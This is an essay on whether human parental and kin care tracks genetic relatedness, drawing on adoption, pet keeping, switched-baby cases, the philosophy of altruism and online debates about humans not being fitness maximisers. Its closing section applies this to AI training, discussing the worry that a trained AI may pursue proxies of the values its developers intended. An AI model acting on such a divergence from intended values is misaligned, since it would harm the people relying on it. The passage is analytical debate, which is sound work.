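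The claim that pets elicit parental care is better supported than the claim that they are parasites. In the 1940s the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large forehead, low-set eyes and full cheeks elicit care in adults, and many young mammals and some adult pets have these features. Scientific American's *Why Do We Have Pets?* describes experiments in which students performed a delicate task with tweezers faster and more deftly after looking at cute baby animals. Establishing parasitism would require evidence that owners have fewer surviving children or grandchildren because of their pets. Dogs have guarded homes and helped hunters, so some owners may have gained from keeping them.

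Luke Stoeckel and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 14 mothers as they looked at photographs of their own child and their own dog. Photographs of both raised activity in areas associated with emotion and reward, but only those of the child activated a midbrain region that the researchers linked to attachment. Archer's account predicts this overlap, but these areas respond to many pleasant things, and 14 women are too few to establish the difference between responses to child and dog.

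*Biology Culture and the Origins of Pet Keeping* (2015) argues that no such account explains why pet keeping varies so much between societies and periods. It shows that dog breeds in the United States rise and fall in popularity as fashions do, and concludes that people mostly learn to keep pets by imitation, helped by parental urges and a liking for infantile features. Fashion can explain an owner's choice of breed better than the owner's grief when the dog dies. The psychologist Stewart-Williams, in *In Case You Missed It…*, says that pets can also be protectors, tools or friends, and applies the parental explanation only to those that are surrogate children.

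Birth rates have fallen in many countries where more people now keep dogs, but this does not show that dogs are replacing children, as some have claimed, because people may have fewer children for other reasons and then want company. In a review, Laura Gillet and Enikő Kubinyi (2025) concluded that only a small minority of owners treat their dogs like human babies, and that many choose a dog because it demands less than a child. Couples with both a young child and a dog are also common. A better test would follow the same people over time and compare the later births of those who got a dog with those of similar people who did not.

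### What each explanation predicts

The by-product explanation, in which kinship cues mistakenly trigger care for non-relatives, has three main alternatives. People may care for non-relatives to gain return favours and a good reputation, because they have learned what a parent or godparent should do, or because humans have a general capacity for love that was never specific to kin. All four explanations can account for a devoted adoptive mother, but they make different predictions about siblings raised together and children who join a family late in childhood.

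| Explanation | An adopted and a genetic child, together from infancy | A child adopted at eight |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiring cues | Nearly equal devotion from parents; the children feel like siblings and are not attracted to each other | Weaker attachment, and less aversion between the children |
| Reciprocity and reputation | Equal treatment where others can see it, less in private | Care depends on what the child can return and who is watching |
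| Learned roles | Equal treatment wherever custom makes the adoptee a full child | The same treatment as a child adopted at birth |
| General capacity for love | Devotion depends on the individuals and their time together | Attachment can grow as strong, given time |

The American evidence on siblings partly fits the second row, since parents usually treated siblings equally in school enrolment, which neighbours can see, but not in the time they spent with them. The Himba show the same contrast between visible gifts and everyday care. But 90 percent equality in schooling is weak evidence, because most families send none of their children to private school. The parents in Gibson's study spent more on the adopted child, which fits the learned-role and general-love readings better. A strict cue account cannot easily explain why parents judged virtual twins differently, because they had raised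 both children since infancy. Knowledge of the adoption or the children's own behaviour must have mattered.

Children adopted late seem to be at a disadvantage. Linda van den Dries and colleagues (2009) combined studies of attachment and found that children adopted before their first birthday were as securely attached to their parents as non-adopted children were, while those adopted later were less secure. Richard Barth and Marianne Berry (1988) found that about one in ten Californian adoptions of children aged three or more broke down, and that the risk rose with the child's age. These findings favour the idea that bonding depends on an early period over the idea that parenthood is a role adults can take up at any time. But children adopted late have often suffered neglect or several changes of home, which makes them harder to care for and less ready to trust anyone. To separate the effect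 of late adoption from that of earlier hardship, researchers would need to study late-adopted children who had been well cared for until their adoption, and such children are rare.

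## Whether kin-directed care is a proxy or a partial valuing of relatedness

Devoted adoptive parents prove that people can love a child without a genetic tie. Such parents may still value the tie, since a couple may adore their adopted daughter and still wish they had been able to conceive. Part of the disagreement about human motives comes from using "tracking" in three different senses.

### Three senses of tracking

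The most modest claim is that care varies with relatedness, whatever the cause. For example, people give more to a sister than to a cousin. Evidence on gifts, wills, visits and the treatment of stepchildren mostly supports this claim.

A more demanding claim is that the mind estimates relatedness and adjusts care to the estimate, as the kinship index is supposed to do. Testing this requires people whose cues conflict with the facts or with each other. The student surveys provide such a test, because years of living together mattered only for people who had not seen their mother with the newborn. But the mind could estimate relatedness without the person valuing it. The brain monitors the concentration of salt in the blood and produces thirst accordingly, but a thirsty person wants water, not a particular concentration of salt.

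The hardest claim to establish is that people want the genetic tie for its own sake. Testing it requires choices in which people can have the tie without the shared childhood, likeness or heir that usually comes with it, or all of these without the tie. Even if people want the tie, their care may not vary with relatedness, because they can be mistaken about who their relatives are. For example, a man who cares intensely about descent may leave everything he owns to another man's son because his wife deceived him about who the father was.

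### Four imagined agents

The table shows how four simplified agents would treat the cases that distinguish these claims. The fitness maximiser does whatever most increases its inclusive fitness. The valuer of relatedness wants, among other things, a genetic tie to the people it cares for. The cue follower responds to pregnancy, early contact and likeness, and ignores what others tell it about descent. The role follower fulfils the customary duties of a parent, stepparent or aunt.

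| Case | Fitness maximiser | Valuer of relatedness | Cue follower | Role follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepchild | Helps only where it pays, for example by keeping a partner | May be fond of the child but would prefer a related one | Cares if they met in the child's infancy, otherwise little | Does what custom asks of a stepparent |
| Infant adopted at birth | Does not adopt unless the child is kin or useful | May love the child and regret the missing tie | Cares almost as it would for a child of its own | Cares as for its own if custom makes the adoptee a full child |
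| Identical twin's child | Values it as much as its own | Values the tie as much as the tie to its own child, even if they have never met | Treats it like any niece it sees equally often | Treats it as a niece |
| Child whom a DNA test shows to be another man's | Stops helping unless it still gains something | Feels a loss, and may or may not go on caring | Carries on as before | Depends on whether custom counts the husband or the genetic father |
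| Children offered replacement DNA | Refuses | Refuses if the tie consists of DNA, may accept if it consists of descent | Accepts | Accepts |

Hardly anyone behaves like a fitness maximiser. In the comments on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Rob Bensinger noted that wealthier countries tend to have lower birth rates, so a maximiser might do best by having many poor children with few options. Most parents would find that plan repellent. TekhneMakre pointed out that sperm banks pay donors, whereas maximisers would pay the banks. Martin Randall replied that the banks accept only 1 to 10 percent of applicants and that the rules for donors make it harder to find a partner, though he still counted the payments as evidence against maximising. Shoshannah Tekofsky said she knew people who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind, but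 thought they were a small minority.

The other three agents are harder to rule out. Nearly equal devotion to adopted infants fits the cue follower and the role follower, and lower average care for stepchildren fits all three to some degree. Researchers do not seem to have tested the case of the twin's child. The replacement DNA case is hypothetical, and the commenter TurnTrout doubted that it tests much. DNA and the information it carries always went together in human evolution, so selection for spreading genes cannot be distinguished from selection for spreading that information in any form.

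Couples' choices before they have a child favour the view that people value relatedness itself, rather than only responding to cues of it. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* mentions the many people who go through IVF, fertilisation in a laboratory, as evidence that they want children and not just sex. A more informative case is a variety of IVF, available since 1992, in which embryologists inject a single sperm into an egg, so that men with very few sperm can father children. Many of these couples could have used donor sperm, which is cheaper and usually spares the woman surgery to collect her eggs. Yet many chose the injection, and the use of donor sperm in Britain fell sharply. People who responded only to cues would have little reason to choose it, because the woman gives birth and the man holds the baby from the first day in either case. However, the couples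 may also have wanted a child who looked like the father, or wished to avoid explaining a donor to their relatives.

### When parents learn the truth

A man's reaction to disproved paternity is hard to interpret, because he usually learns about his partner's infidelity at the same time. In 2009 the journalist Ruth Padawer described in The New York Times Magazine a Pennsylvania man who found out that his daughter was not genetically his. He kept spending time with her as her father, but he resented paying child support once his former wife had married the girl's genetic father. Other men have cut off contact. The cases that become public mostly come from lawsuits over money, so they are weak evidence of how the average man reacts.

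Cases in which a clinic used the wrong sperm are a better test, because nobody was unfaithful. In Leeds, a white woman gave birth to mixed-race twins after a hospital mixed up two men's sperm. In 2003 the High Court in London held that the other man was the legal father, but the twins stayed with the couple who were raising them. In Singapore, a mother sued the clinic for the cost of bringing up her healthy daughter. The Court of Appeal rejected that claim in 2017, but awarded her damages for the loss of "genetic affinity", set at 30 percent of the cost. So a parent can keep and raise a child and still regard the missing genetic tie as a loss. Part of that loss was that strangers remarked on how little the girl looked like her family, which would also trouble a parent who responded only to cues of kinship or to the parental role.

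When parents discover that a hospital switched their baby or a clinic switched their embryo, they also learn that their genetic child is living with strangers. They can then choose between their genetic tie to that child and the history they share with the child they have raised.

| Case | Child's age at the decision | What the families did |
|---|---|---|
| California, switched embryos, born 2019 | About 4 months | Exchanged the babies and stayed close |
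| El Salvador, hospital switch, born 2015 | About 4 months | Exchanged the babies |
| Assam, India, hospital switch, born 2015 | Nearly 3 years | Tried to exchange the boys, who cried and clung, and then kept them |
| Okinawa, Japan, hospital switch, born 1971 | 6 years | Exchanged the girls, one of whom kept returning to the mother who had raised her |
| Cannes, France, hospital switch, born 1994 | 10 years | Met, but kept the girls they had raised |

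In the California case, each woman had been pregnant with the baby, given birth to it and cared for it for months. A parent who followed only those cues would have kept the baby, but the families gave the babies up because they learned that they were not genetically theirs. However, a parent who cared only about the genetic tie would have exchanged a ten-year-old as readily as an infant. The families in Assam and France acted as if the tie mattered but a few years of shared life mattered more.

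These exchanges of babies are a handful of cases that reached the newspapers, and the parents were not always free to choose. In Georgia in 2024, Krystena Murray gave up a five-month-old boy she had carried after a clinic's error. She said she had wanted to keep him, but his genetic parents had sued for custody. Parents may also exchange babies because they think it fairer to the other couple or better for the children.

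Parents' attempts to find a genetic child they have never met are stronger evidence that the tie itself matters, because early contact cannot explain them. Ernest and Regina Twigg of Florida learned shortly before their nine-year-old daughter Arlena died in 1988 that she was not genetically theirs. They traced their genetic daughter, Kimberly Mays, whom another man was raising, and went to court to gain access to her. Their grief for Arlena may have made them want Kimberly more. They also lived in a society that treats blood as the basis of parenthood, as Schneider said of Europeans and Americans generally. If they learned to value the tie from that society, they still valued it, but selection would explain less of their motivation.

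### Whether selection would produce a basic desire for the child's welfare

Philosophers have asked a related question about whether parents' motives are ultimate or instrumental. A desire is ultimate if a person wants its object for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it as a means to something else. The *London Review of Books* review of *Unto Others* describes the widespread suspicion that people who help others ultimately want the "inner glow" of doing good. On that view, a mother feeds her baby to relieve her own distress at its crying.

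In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that selection would probably not have left parents caring for their children only to make themselves feel better. *Review of Unto Others* objects that parental care, their main example, is the kind of human caring that evolution explains most easily, which makes it a good test here. Suppose a mother has noticed that her child needs help. If she ultimately desires its welfare, she needs only to act on that desire. If she wants only to feel better, the child's need must first make her feel bad, and the feeling must then make her help. If each step works 95 percent of the time, the first mother helps in 95 percent of cases and the second in about 90 percent. A mother with both motives fails to help only when both fail, so if they fail independently she helps in 99.5 percent of cases. Sober and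 Wilson thought that selection would favour having both.

Stich, in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2007), found none of their arguments convincing. He thought the most promising one depends on how the mind stores and uses beliefs. A selfish parent might have a built-in belief, which no evidence could change, that neglecting the child will bring misery. That parent would care for the child as reliably as one who loved the child for its own sake. Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, added that it may be premature to look for an evolutionary explanation of ultimate desires for other people's well-being when it is unclear that anyone has them.

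In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, the philosopher Armin Schulz tried to establish how much of the original case survives these objections. Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, described the difficulty that a selfish mind can evolve to behave just as an altruistic one does. He later proposed comparing how much thinking each kind of mind requires. A parent who simply wants her child to be well does not spend time and energy working out whether each act of help will benefit herself. Piccinini and Schulz, in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, concluded that an ultimate desire to help others for their own sake is adaptive when the desire is reliable across generations and so need not be learned. A parent's desire to help a baby seems to qualify, since babies have needed help in every generation. A desire to help a particular cousin less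 clearly qualifies.

Schulz's efficiency argument is plausible, but no experiment has yet shown that parents' minds work this way. The two sides disagree about whether a mother ultimately wants her child's welfare or her own comfort, and neither of these is a desire to spread her genes. Sober and Wilson's reasoning counts against such a desire, because a mother who wanted only to spread her genes would have to infer that the crying baby carried them and that feeding it would help them spread, and each inference could fail.

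### Whether ancestral people could have wanted fitness

Quintin Pope, who is sceptical of comparisons between evolution and AI training, argued in the comments on Soares's essay that people could not have evolved to value inclusive fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it. He said that selection acts on how brains learn and what they find rewarding, and that each person forms values during life from the concepts available to them. He compared expecting this process to produce a desire for fitness itself to trying to land a plane at an unknown airport by changing the shape of its fuselage before take-off. James Payor replied that ancestral people probably had some sense of how numerous their descendants were or how powerful their family was. Pope agreed that they had related concepts, and thought people were more likely to value those than fitness itself.

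A commenter on *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used*, a post about training AI systems on human feedback, went further, arguing that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours', and that this number is a very good proxy for fitness. If having the concept were enough, people should have evolved to plan for as many grandchildren as possible. The commenter preferred a couple of grandchildren to none, but found a hundred less appealing and was far more motivated to read books. The post's author replied that evolution could have given people some desire for surviving grandchildren, and to a degree had. For selection to strengthen that desire, genes would have to affect how strongly people felt it, and some people would have to plan by it, carry out their plans and do better as a result.

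The reply weakens Pope's argument by showing that having a concept is not enough. But one person's feelings about a hundred grandchildren are poor evidence about ancestral people, and people in many societies have regarded having a lot of descendants as a great blessing. Planning for the most births could also have reduced the number of surviving grandchildren, as the arithmetic of infanticide shows. Ancestral people may have been unable to forecast which choices would give them more grandchildren decades later, in which case feelings about the child in front of them would have been a better guide.

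Pope's argument applies less well to descent. No ancestor could calculate *r*, but most peoples have had some idea that a child comes from particular parents. People could therefore have come to value descent without valuing inclusive fitness, and the parents of switched babies behave roughly as if they do.

Kaj Sotala thinks it is a mistake to call fitness the target of selection. He gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths and lets most of the pale ones breed, but fewer of the dark ones. The gene variant for paleness then leaves 45 copies for each one in the parents' generation, and the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours paleness, but the breeder was selecting for pale moths, not fitness. In the same way, Sotala argues, selection favoured people who wanted children and cared for them,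 and most people still want to have children and care for them.

This is a fair description of how selection works on any one trait, and it agrees with Symons's point that nothing in human design specifies maximising fitness. But it leaves out the principle that unites traits such as feeding one's baby, avoiding sex with a sibling and favouring a niece over a cousin. They all make sense given how relatedness affects the spread of genes, and biologists used that principle to predict some of them. Calling fitness a measure also does not settle whether a desire that once served reproduction will continue to do so. Modern contraception, for example, changes the effect of sexual desire on births without changing the desire.

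### One sibling against many strangers

Commenters on *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* tried to work out how much a person should care about humanity "in purely genetic terms". One assumed that each step to more distant relatives doubles their number and halves their genetic weight, so that each group counts as much as one sibling. Reaching eight billion people takes 33 doublings, so all of humanity would count about 33 times as much as a sibling.

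The assumption does not match real relatedness. If every couple has two children, a person has one sibling (*r* = 0.5), four first cousins (0.125 each) and 16 second cousins (0.031 each). Each group is four times as large as the one before and its members are a quarter as related, so the whole group counts as much as one sibling. But about 17 groups are enough to include everyone, though this figure is rough because real family trees overlap. The answer depends much more on what the agent is counting than on the exact number of groups.

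| What the agent counts | One sibling | One stranger | Strangers needed to outweigh a sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on how common its genes are, as in Hamilton's rule | 0.5 | about 0 | No number is enough |
| Shared descent, however remote | 0.5 | about 0.000000001 on average | About 500 million |
| All matching DNA | 99.95% | 99.9% | 2 |

The last row includes the DNA that everyone shares, which Hamilton's rule leaves out. Many people would save a brother before two strangers, but few would let two million strangers die to save him. So most people care a great deal about a brother and somewhat about everyone else, but do not strictly value gene copies under any of these definitions.

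### The analogy with AI training

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguished the claim that people do not literally pursue inclusive fitness from the claim that an AI that valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness would create a bad future. The human evidence strongly supports the first claim. It also shows that an attachment can persist without the fitness benefit that led selection to favor it, as when people give parental care to dogs or raise children unrelated to them. Soares expects something similar from AI systems that developers train to act kindly. But the evidence does not support describing human motives as unrelated to fitness. Love of one's children has persisted through the arrival of cities, writing and contraception, and many people also value descent to some extent.

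How far either finding applies to AI is disputed. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objected that an animal's learning dies with it, and that selection then only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. He contrasted this with AI training, which adjusts the system that does the thinking. He added that modern systems learn what people mean by kindness from human writing, whereas no ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness. Payor answered that training does not act on a separate store of values either, but favours whatever internal changes improve the score, however they do so. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes that Pope is arguing that human evolution doesn't support anyone's case, including his own. If he is right, Soares loses an example, but that is no reason to expect training to succeed.

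Parental love is the more encouraging comparison for AI if training can instil concern for people directly, as selection instilled concern for children. If training can only reward behaviour that usually accompanies such concern, the more worrying comparison with fitness fits better. Studies of how parents treat their children cannot show which comparison fits, because that depends on what AI systems learn. Researchers would have to examine the systems themselves.
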